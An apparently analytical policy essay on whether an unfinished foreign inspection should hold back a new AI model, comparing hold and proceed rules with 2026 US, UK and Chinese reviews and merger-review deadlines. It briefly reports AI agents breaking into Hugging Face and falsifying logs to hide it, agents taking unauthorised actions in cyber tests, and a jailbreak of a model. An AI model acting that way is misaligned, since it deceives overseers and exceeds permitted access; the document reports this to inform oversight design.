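# Should an unfinished foreign inspection block a new AI model? Default rules for inspections between states

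## What is the question, and why would an inspection be unfinished?

Governments that compete in artificial intelligence could agree to inspections, in which another state, or a body acting for several states, examines a country's most advanced AI models before the public can use them. Researchers have studied for some years how inspections might work, mostly with the United States and China in mind, but as of December 2026 no states had announced an agreement to carry them out. An agreement would need a default rule, which determines whether a model waits or goes ahead if it is ready, or a time limit has passed, and no decision has come.

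Suppose a company in state A finishes a model on day 0 and wants to sell access to it at once. A and its rival, state B, have agreed to inspect each other's models, and B's inspectors need 35 days. A is the host state, because its company built the model, and B is the inspecting state. What may the company do between day 0 and day 35?

Under a hold rule, the company may not deploy the model (offer it to anyone outside the company) until the inspectors finish, whether that takes 35 days or 90. Under a proceed rule, the company may deploy once a set time has passed, unless B has objected. The clock is that time limit together with the events that start, stop and restart it. If the clock is 30 days and the inspection takes 35, the company deploys on day 30, and B's inspectors spend their last five days on a model that people are already using.

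If the clock were 60 days, the choice of rule would hardly matter in this case, because the rules lead to different outcomes only when the inspection outlasts the clock. When that happens, a hold rule delays A, while a proceed rule makes B accept a model it has not finished checking. Under a hold rule, B can also keep a model off the market by doing nothing, whereas under a proceed rule it has to object and presumably give a reason.

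If negotiators cannot agree on this point and leave it out of the agreement, the default is whatever the host state's law allows, which may differ between the two sides. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (Lee and Hedlin, October 2026) describes an American industry that still largely regulates itself, with no federal law that specifically obliges AI companies to report dangerous capabilities to the government. A US developer would then probably be free to deploy on day 0. The paper also reports that China's internet regulator has recently demanded safety tests and model traceability, and that officials have visited laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. A Chinese developer might therefore have to wait, though for its own government rather than the foreign inspectors. Omitting the clause would thus work as a proceed rule with no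 waiting period in the United States and as something like a discretionary hold in China.

### Deployment, internal use and training

Both rules concern deployment, not internal use or training. Internal use is the developer's own use of a model before or without deployment, for example to write code or help with AI research. Training is the long computation that produces a model. A rule on one of these three activities does not restrict the other two. In the case above, even with deployment on hold, the company could still use the model in its own laboratory on day 1 or start training a successor on day 2, and it may gain considerably from doing so.

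Proposals for AI agreements target different points in this sequence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a deployment rule, under which developers would test how far a model widens access to weapons of mass destruction and would have to deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying it on a large scale. Much of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concerns a training rule that would bar states from running any training computation above an agreed size. A government that mainly fears what its rival does inside the laboratory would get little from a hold on deployment alone.

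One advantage of regulating deployment is that outsiders can usually see it. If A's company opens its model to paying customers on day 10, B will know by day 11. To learn whether the company is using the model internally, B would have to find out what A's data centres are being used for, which is much harder. A company can later withdraw a model if it sells access through its own servers, but not if it has published the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Lee and Hedlin note that developers who publish weights also see much less of how people use or misuse their systems. If a company plans to publish the weights, an inspection that ends five days late may therefore be of no use.

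### What the inspectors have to find out

The AI models in question are neural networks, each consisting of an enormous set of weights and the code that runs them. Nobody can currently tell everything a model will do by examining its weights, so inspectors have to run it and watch. They need to establish that the model they see is the one A will deploy, what it can do, and how it behaves.

Inspectors need to confirm that the model they test is the one being deployed, because a developer that expects trouble could show them a weaker one. Scher and Thiergart propose using a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and prevents either side from extracting the other's secrets. The inspectors would test the model inside it and later check that the deployed weights and code match those they tested. Nvidia already sells processors with such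 a feature. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, and the inspectors' adversary would be a state.

Baker and colleagues define the problem more broadly. A state has to verify that its rival's declared uses of large-scale computing are as described, so that a given model came from the stated training and has the stated test results. It also has to verify that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres. They propose six largely independent layers of checking. One uses security features inside the AI chips. Two use external devices that either intercept the data passing between chips or measure things like power consumption. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. The layers that rely on people need little preparation, but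 nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The technical layers are more promising, but Baker and colleagues expect them to remain open to circumvention until research and infrastructure improve substantially.

This research has recently become a joint effort between Chinese and Western authors. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) distinguish verification by oversight, by proof and by infrastructure. They say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need further testing, which matches the earlier work.

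Scher and Thiergart point out that greater access, such as visits to data centres, can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. But visits and interviews take time to arrange, and the host may dispute them because they are intrusive. Inspections will therefore probably be slower until the hardware is ready.

Even if the inspectors have the right model, they must still find out what it can do, and a quick test may understate this. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, argued in a July 2026 briefing on cyber risk that low-budget evaluations lead people to underestimate a model's capabilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive." A model that fails to break into a system on a small computing budget may succeed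 on a large one. If the same holds for time, a short deadline makes the result less certain and also makes inspectors more likely to judge the model safe.

Behaviour is harder still, because a model may never do something it is capable of, or may do it only in unusual circumstances. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that during a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. An inspector who questioned a single copy of such a model, or relied on the model's own logs, might miss this behaviour.

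Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the science of evaluation was at an early stage, so evaluators might be unable to test for important properties even if the problems of identity and security were solved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both of them worked, wrote in its *Summary* of their paper that, as of 2026, capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. This is hardly independent confirmation, and MIRI campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. But the UK institute, which does not campaign for a halt, has much the same concern.

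Secrecy on both sides slows all of this down. A's company does not want B to copy its weights or learn its training methods. B does not want A to see its tests, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass them, and because a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon reveals what B knows about building one. Each side will want to examine the equipment and software before anyone runs anything, and that could easily take a good part of the 35 days.

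### Four reasons for an overrun

Suppose that on day 35 the inspectors report that they need another three weeks. One explanation is that the technical work is hard. Perhaps the model did something odd on day 28 and they want to know why. The agreement exists to permit this sort of delay. Another explanation is that B has too few inspectors, and the team was still busy with an earlier model on day 0. A third is that the host is obstructing the inspection. A's company may have granted access late, limited the number of queries, or supplied documents that didn't address what the inspectors had asked. Finally, B may be stalling because its own developers are behind and every week of waiting helps them catch up.

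Governments' experience of testing at home provides good evidence for the first two. The last two are conjecture for AI, because no state has yet inspected a rival's unreleased model under an agreement, but they have some basis. Baker and colleagues assume that a state in breach might refuse to cooperate, and they suggest treating refusal as a violation in itself or as a sign of one, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

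That answer works well for a flat refusal, but much less well when a host cooperates slowly and has a respectable reason, and in AI such a reason is always available. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training their own models on the output of American ones. China called the charge groundless (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). A thorough inspection consists largely of asking a model many questions and recording the answers, so five weeks of Chinese testing could look to an American developer very much like distillation under the cover of an official inspection. If the developer then limited the number of queries, an outsider could not easily tell whether it was obstructing the inspection or being prudent.

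All four explanations lead to an unfinished inspection on day 35, and the default rule applies regardless of the cause. Under a hold rule, A has no reason to obstruct, since it would only delay itself, but B can gain by dragging out the inspection. Under a proceed rule, A can gain by obstructing, and B has no reason to stall.

### One team and a new model every three weeks

A shortage of inspectors is the easiest of the four to put into numbers. Suppose A's developers together finish a model every three weeks, and B has one team, which inspects one model at a time and takes five weeks for each. The table shows the timeline for the first four models in days, including when a 30-day clock would run out if it started when each model was ready.

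| Model | Ready | Inspection begins | Inspection ends | 30-day clock runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 30 |
| 2 | 21 | 35 | 70 | 51 |
| 3 | 42 | 70 | 105 | 72 |
| 4 | 63 | 105 | 140 | 93 |

Under a hold rule, the first model waits 35 days and each later model waits 14 days longer than the one before, because the team needs 35 days per model and gets a new one every 21. The *n*th model is ready on day 21(*n* − 1), its inspection ends on day 35*n*, and it waits 14*n* + 21 days. The eighteenth model, ready just before the end of the first year, would wait 273 days. If its developers kept up their pace, they would have 13 newer models waiting for release by the time it came out.

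The proceed rule fails differently. The clock on the first model runs out five days before the inspectors finish, which may be tolerable. The clock on the third runs out two days after they start, and from the fourth model onwards it runs out before they start, so the whole inspection comes after deployment. If the team instead stopped inspecting each model on the day it was deployed and turned to the next, it would spend 30 days on the first model and 21 on each later one, and would never complete an inspection.

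Hiring a second team would keep the backlog from growing, because two teams can take on a model every two and a half weeks on average, which is faster than models arrive. But each model would still need 35 days, and B could not necessarily halve that by doubling the staff, so a default rule would still be necessary.

These figures are assumptions, and the 35 days in particular is not an estimate of how long a real inspection would take. The pace of releases is plausible. Lee and Hedlin cite Stanford's AI Index, which counted 59 notable models released by American developers in 2025, or about one every six days. If each inspection took 35 days, a foreign inspectorate would need six teams to examine them all. An agreement would surely exempt many of these models, but if it covered a third, two teams would still be at work for almost the whole year.

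Existing testing bodies are small by comparison. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The best figure for its budget is probably the $11 million in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), which comes from the agency's own budget office. Members of Congress put the latest allocation at $10 million in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), and Lee and Hedlin give $15 million. *NIST Budget Update* also shows a request to raise the budget to $28 million in fiscal 2027. Part of the increase would fund analysis of advanced Chinese models, which CAISI can do without anyone's agreement once a model is public.

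Britain spends much more. The AI Security Institute reports a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before deployment. In October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That would nearly triple the annual budget if it all arrived in one year, but add much less each year if spread over several. CAISI's $11 million would pay for a dozen specialists or slightly more at the British ratio of money to technical staff, though this is a crude measure.

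The AI Security Institute, which has the larger budget, had examined more than 30 advanced models by December 2025, after two years of testing. It averaged about 15 a year, though the pace was rising. A developer that released a model every three weeks would produce 17 a year. The institute also worked with companies that chose to let it in, so it did not have to ask whether they had shown it the right model or negotiate over every cable, as inspectors from a rival state would.

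China has no counterpart to either body. Lee and Hedlin describe oversight divided among the internet regulator, several ministries and the state planning commission. They say that some of these lack technical capacity, and that much of the expertise is in private institutes with no authority to demand access to a company's best models. If B in the invented case were China, it is not clear who would travel to carry out the inspection.

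### Where the talks stand in December 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but the commitments they have announced give neither state a right to examine the other's models. In Beijing in May 2026, their leaders discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. Both governments announced it after the Washington summit in late September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with a further exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports the same two commitments, drawing on both sides' statements.

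The closest the talks have come to the subject is a remark by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Each government would still test its own country's models and only compare methods with the other, which is not inspection. The exchange might well be useful groundwork, though, since inspectors and hosts would eventually have to agree on tests.

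Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it will work. A promise like this doesn't need a default rule, because it doesn't provide for any checks that could be late.

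Even the incident channel is incomplete. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. The Asia Society, a New York-based institution that studies US-Asian relations, made a similar point about the whole dialogue in a July paper. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that endorsement by leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" if there are no agencies that can evaluate models and set thresholds.

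The US government has gone somewhat further with its own companies. On 3 December the White House announced that six of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Such auditors could one day give foreign inspectors records to check, but for now they answer to the companies that hire them, and no other state is involved.

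Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Lee and Hedlin are more hopeful about the talks but also expect binding and verifiable agreements to take a long time. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

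## What did governments do in 2026 when a review was unfinished?

There were no foreign inspections to study, so the closest evidence from 2026 comes from governments that reviewed their own companies' models and from a British institute that tested American models by invitation. Most of the cases are American. Within ten days in June, the US government announced a framework that could not stop a release, then issued an order that made two models unavailable to everyone.

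### The June order and its 30-day window

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were advanced enough for the framework to cover, aided by a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer would choose these partners together, and the partners would use their early access to protect critical infrastructure.

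The length of the window was disputed. In an earlier draft, it was reportedly up to 90 days. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), Trump withdrew that draft on 21 May, reportedly because he was concerned that it would hinder American companies competing with Chinese models. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm. The 35-day inspection in the invented case would have fitted only within the 90-day window.

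Nothing in the order covers a review that is unfinished on day 30. The agencies don't have to reach a decision, the order has no procedure for extending the window, and section 3(c) rules out reading that part of the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm WilmerHale, concludes that the government has no veto and that developers keep control of their release dates. This is a weak proceed rule, since under the framework the government could not stop a release even if it objected in time.

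The 30 days end at the release to trusted partners, and the order does not limit how long a model may stay with those partners before public release. The order's bar on licensing applies only to the section that contains it. The general provisions preserve agencies' existing legal authority, which would include the Commerce Department's control of exports.

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had seen no details before a briefing on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose the contents or say when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News covered it again. It may well contain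 a rule for late reviews, but a foreign government could not have looked up what happens to an American model whose review is late.

### A block three days after release

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that use it to find and repair flaws in software. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private groups had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

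At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

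Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and with it Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and the directive gave no details of the government's concern. But Anthropic also reports that government testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

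On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a select group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and access returned the next day. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

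Neither default, as usually stated, covers a model already on the market. In effect, though, the government reopened a review and imposed a hold until it was satisfied. The hold lasted 18 days. It had no set deadline, and when it began nobody outside the government could have told customers how long to expect it to last.

Anthropic also had to make concessions to get its models back. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), lists further commitments, including one to work with the government on protocols and releases for "future models". These commitments went beyond the original dispute, which was over one jailbreak. Whoever controls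 a hold can bargain for more than the answer to the original question, and under an inspection agreement a rival state could control it.

### OpenAI's limited launch

GPT-5.6 was ready while Anthropic's models were still restricted. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month and had thought it might need to stagger the release. OpenAI had not expected the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The limited launch took place on 26 June, and OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* described it as a short-term step taken at the government's request.

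OpenAI said the government supported a wider launch soon, unless further testing raised concerns. No one announced when the testing would end, and the company waited, even though the government's position as OpenAI described it sounds like a proceed rule. CAISI ran the tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given its approval, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the limited one.

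A White House official rejected that description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies.

The June order allowed OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 before the review was finished, but in practice the model was under a hold. OpenAI had a finished product and wanted to sell it widely, but didn't. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had forced its competitor Anthropic to take models off the market. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also received a warning call from Lutnick even after the company had shared its plan for a limited release with senior officials, as The Decoder reported from an account in The Information. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before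 Anthropic withdrew its models, so the Anthropic order is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Still, a company that knows its government can take a model off the market after launch has good reason to wait for a review that it could legally ignore.

### Was this licensing without a law?

The government had a serious reason to want time. Recent models let an attacker find and exploit software flaws much faster than defenders can repair them, and Arnold & Porter's lawyers gave this as the background to the June order. If trusted organisations get a model some weeks before everyone else, they can use it to find their own flaws first. That delay would be useful even if the reviewers never reached a conclusion. But this is a better argument for a fixed delay, long enough to make the repairs, than for a hold that lasts until officials are satisfied.

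OpenAI used the same consideration to argue against the practice. It said that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from those who need them, including cyber defenders and foreign partners. Altman's own complaint was narrower, and seems to have been less about the wait than about who chose the customers. He called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but objected to "the government picking the customers".

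Other critics questioned the legal basis for these actions. Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein titled their analysis of the June order "AI Governance by Phone Call" when they wrote about it for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security (cited in Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration that even justified interventions can do harm if the process is "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable" (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They asked which legal powers the government meant to use, and whether a company would get notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, a timeline for the decision and an appeal. They also asked about changes to models that officials had requested, perhaps informally, with export controls as the alternative.

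The charge of licensing without a law is largely fair for the two June cases, though less so for Anthropic's. The order on Fable and Mythos invoked export control, a power Congress has delegated, but the senators questioned how it applied to foreign nationals inside the United States. For GPT-5.6, the government cited no legal power and said it needed none because OpenAI had chosen to cooperate.

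Few of these critics oppose holds in principle. The senators wanted a statute that would still let the government act quickly against real risks. Anthropic, which had just lost access to its own product, went further and said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Congress had not created such a process when several developers signed an accord with the White House in late September. The accord is also voluntary, and the internal safety teams and external auditors promised under it do not amount to a power to hold back a model. The administration's tone changed somewhat in the autumn. On 9 October the president's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI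 developers not share models*. But a developer could presumably meet this reporting duty without delaying a launch.

### The foreign inspector waits outside

The AI Security Institute is the closest equivalent to a foreign inspector in these cases. In June a British minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This access depended on the developers' goodwill, which was tested in September.

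Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, for approved partners only, and the UK institute did not get to test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model. In a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

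Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* repeats a senior official's explanation that Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

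It is unclear how strictly the companies followed the request. The American official called it the policy for "every new frontier model", yet the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The American tests on that model may have finished early, or the policy may have been looser than the official suggested. The request is probably linked to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1, but this is unproven because Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision.

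Mythos 5.1, at least, was released when it was ready, although the foreign test had not begun. The host government's own review had priority. In the invented case, A's government might use the first 30 days for its own tests and let B's inspectors in only afterwards. If the company then launches on day 30, B starts work on launch day, even though nobody has missed a deadline or obstructed anything. An agreement could therefore give B a long review period but no time to test before launch, if the two reviews run one after the other and only the first must end before the model is deployed.

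Britain regained its access by asking for it. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, and the next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute would again test leading models before release. He said a summit with King Charles III had helped the conversations. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

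The institute's work in July shows why access after launch is still worth having, even when a pre-release review is finished. Between 25 and 28 July it ran 122 cyber tests and recorded 19 unauthorised actions by agents built on models including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6. Developers had already released both. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the institute found no resulting harm and that reduced safeguards contributed to the risk, so ordinary users may not have seen the same actions. Even so, the tests found this behaviour after American officials had spent weeks on GPT-5.6 and the institute had examined Mythos 5 before its release.

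The European Union got access to Anthropic's Mythos models later than Britain did. When Anthropic announced the first version in April, British testers were already working with it. Of eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe that spoke to Politico, only Germany's said it had opened talks with the company, and it could not test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. In late May Anthropic proposed access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Negotiations over the type and scope of access then took months, and the American export controls complicated them. On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, three months after that model's release. By then Mythos 5.1 had been out for nine days, and Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release*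 (2026) reports that ENISA would not get it.

Britain and the EU are American allies, and neither had a treaty right to inspect or the power to delay a launch, so they had little reason to stall. These cases are good evidence that a host will put its own review first when the foreign inspector has no rights. But we can't infer from them whether a host would behave better under a treaty, or whether Chinese inspectors in California who had the power to delay a launch would use it honestly.

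### China's hold on public services

China has had a hold rule for its own market since August 2023, when the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services came into force. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. This covers practically any chatbot for the general public. In practice, regulators expect both steps before launch, so a provider with an unfinished filing waits to launch.

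The rules on algorithm filing, to which the measures refer, give officials 30 working days to respond after receiving the documents. If the documents are incomplete, officials refuse the filing and must explain why within the same period. The rules do not provide for automatic approval if officials fail to respond in time.

The hold is also narrow. The measures exempt developers that do not offer a service to the public in China, so they do not cover internal use or sales abroad. Much of the assessment concerns what a chatbot may tell Chinese users about politics, which would not be an American inspector's main concern. Because several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, people in other countries can run the models on their own machines whatever the regulator decides about the chatbot in China. This may partly explain why the five senators feared that Chinese models would look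 "more predictable to deploy" than American ones, although China has the stricter default on paper.

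## What does merger review do when the clock runs out?

The American reviews of AI models in 2026 had no published rule for what happened if they ran late. Merger control has had such rules for decades. Large companies that want to merge must first notify the competition authorities and wait. Under both US and EU law, the companies may eventually go ahead if the authority has not decided in time. In the United States the authority can still sue them afterwards, whereas in the EU its silence counts as approval.

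### The American procedure

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 covers mergers above certain sizes. Both companies notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, and one of the two agencies takes the case. The companies then wait 30 days, or 15 if the buyer is making a public cash offer for shares (U.S. Code, *Commerce and Trade*). The agencies can end the wait early. They suspended this practice in 2021 and resumed it in March 2025, but *DAMITT Q1 2026* (2026), a survey of merger reviews by the law firm Dechert, finds that they now end waits early far less often than before the suspension.

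Before the 30 days are up, the agency can send both companies a "second request", a demand for more documents and data. The companies cannot complete the merger until they have substantially complied and then waited again, usually for another 30 days. Only a federal court can lengthen that second wait without their consent. The companies can then merge unless the agency has obtained a court order to stop them, as the FTC explains in its guide to the process.

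The eCFR's *Transmittal Rules* (1978), the regulations that carry out the Act, give an example. The agency sends its requests on day 26. One company answers on day 35 and the other on day 44. The second wait runs for 30 days from the later answer, so it ends on day 74. If an answer does not comply with the rules, the 30 days start only when the company sends one that does.

This gives the agency some room to prolong the review by asking for too much, which Congress tried to limit. Each agency must appoint a senior official with no direct responsibility for the case to hear companies' complaints that a request is unduly burdensome or that they have already complied with it. If a company is withholding requested material, the agency can ask a court to extend the waiting period until the company complies.

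### Why expiry is not approval

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act regulates only when companies may close a merger. Whether the merger is legal depends on Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) describes Section 7 as the primary American law on mergers. If an agency doesn't act during the waiting period, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act does not bar it from suing at any later time.

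In August 2021, during a surge in filings, the FTC said it would send letters warning companies of this before they closed their deals. Christine Wilson, an FTC commissioner, doubted that the surge fully explained the slow reviews. *Statement of Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips and Christine S. Wilson* (2021) repeated her suspicion that "something else is afoot". A commissioner could not be sure why her own agency was late, so a foreign government would have little chance of knowing why B's inspectors were late.

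Clearance by one authority does not bind the others. In 2026, the Justice Department closed its eight-month investigation of Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, and a coalition of state attorneys general then sued to block the deal, according to Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026). An AI agreement among several countries would have the same problem if each country kept the right to object.

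### How companies lengthen their own wait

A second request can delay a deal by many months, so a buyer sometimes prefers a longer first wait. It can withdraw its notification before the 30 days end and file again within two business days, which starts a new 30-day period without a new fee. The eCFR allows this only once, and only if no second request has been issued and the deal has not changed materially. The agency then has about 60 days in total for its first review, which the buyer hopes will be enough.

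After a second request, agencies usually get more time through a timing agreement, in which the companies promise not to close for a set time after they have complied. When the FTC announced its model agreement in 2018, it asked for 60 to 90 days and called this a benchmark rather than an upper limit. The statutory 30 days still expire on schedule, and the companies could then legally close, but they have promised to wait. They get no certainty in return, because the model published by the FTC (2019) preserves its power to challenge the deal after the agreed time has passed.

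The Justice Department (2026) issued its own new model agreement in July. It sets the period at 60 days, down from 90, and if the department sues, the companies may not close the deal until the tenth day after the court's judgment. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Revives Expedited Second Request Review* (2026) explains that the companies give the department time in return for limits on how many employees' files they must search and how many people the department will question. According to the firm, negotiations had become so burdensome that many companies were complying without any agreement, which left the agencies 30 days to read what could be millions of documents.

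The new model also has an optional fast track, which the Justice Department presents as a return to an older practice. The companies first deliver a priority list of material, chosen as most likely to decide the case. The department offers a meeting within 21 days of receiving everything on the list, and within another 14 days it says whether it will close, narrow or continue the investigation. The model sets no deadline for the companies to deliver the material.

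One clause would be worth copying into an inspection agreement because it prevents a reviewer from keeping the clock stopped by finding another missing document every few weeks. After a company certifies that it has complied, the department has 20 days to point out anything missing. The company then has five days to supply it or dispute the point, and the department has seven more to issue a formal notice. If the department misses that last deadline, it can no longer use that gap to deny that the company has complied. If it first raises a gap after the 20 days, the company must still respond, but the deadlines don't change.

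### How long the reviews really last

The two statutory waits add up to 60 days, but in-depth American reviews that ended in 2025 took 12.3 months on average, the highest average in the 15 years covered by Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review* (2026). The average fell to 9.9 months in the first half of 2026. Akin's survey, *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026), reports a lower average of 9.1 months for the same period, partly because it includes reviews that ended without any statement from the agency.

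Both firms count from about the time the companies announced the deal, so the figures include some preparation before filing. A more demanding notification form, introduced in February 2025 and since rescinded, probably lengthened that preparation. But most of the roughly ten months must be spent on gathering documents and on extensions the companies have agreed to. The 30-day limit is real, but it is a poor guide to how long a difficult case will take.

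Few cases are difficult. Akin reports that the two agencies together issued only 41 second requests in fiscal 2025. B could similarly let most models through after a short check and reserve its inspectors for a few. That would ease the staff shortage more than any choice of default rule.

### The European ban and its deadline

Under the European Union's (2004) merger regulation, companies may not complete a large merger until the European Commission has declared it compatible with the common market, unless the Commission grants an exemption. The first phase of review lasts up to 25 working days, or up to 35 if the companies offer commitments, such as selling a factory, or if a member state asks to take over the case. If the Commission has serious doubts, it opens a second phase of up to 90 working days. Commitments offered late in that phase extend the limit to 105, and the companies can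 request or agree to 20 more.

If the Commission misses the deadline in either phase, the regulation treats the merger as approved. In the terms used for AI inspections, this makes it a proceed rule with a long deadline rather than a hold rule. In one respect, it favours the companies more than the American rule does. The Commission can order companies to undo a merger that it has prohibited or that breaks a condition of its approval, but this power does not cover a merger approved because the deadline passed. The Commission can also revoke a clearance decision that rested on incorrect information for which one of the companies was responsible. An AI agreement would need a similar power to revoke approval if a developer showed inspectors a weaker model.

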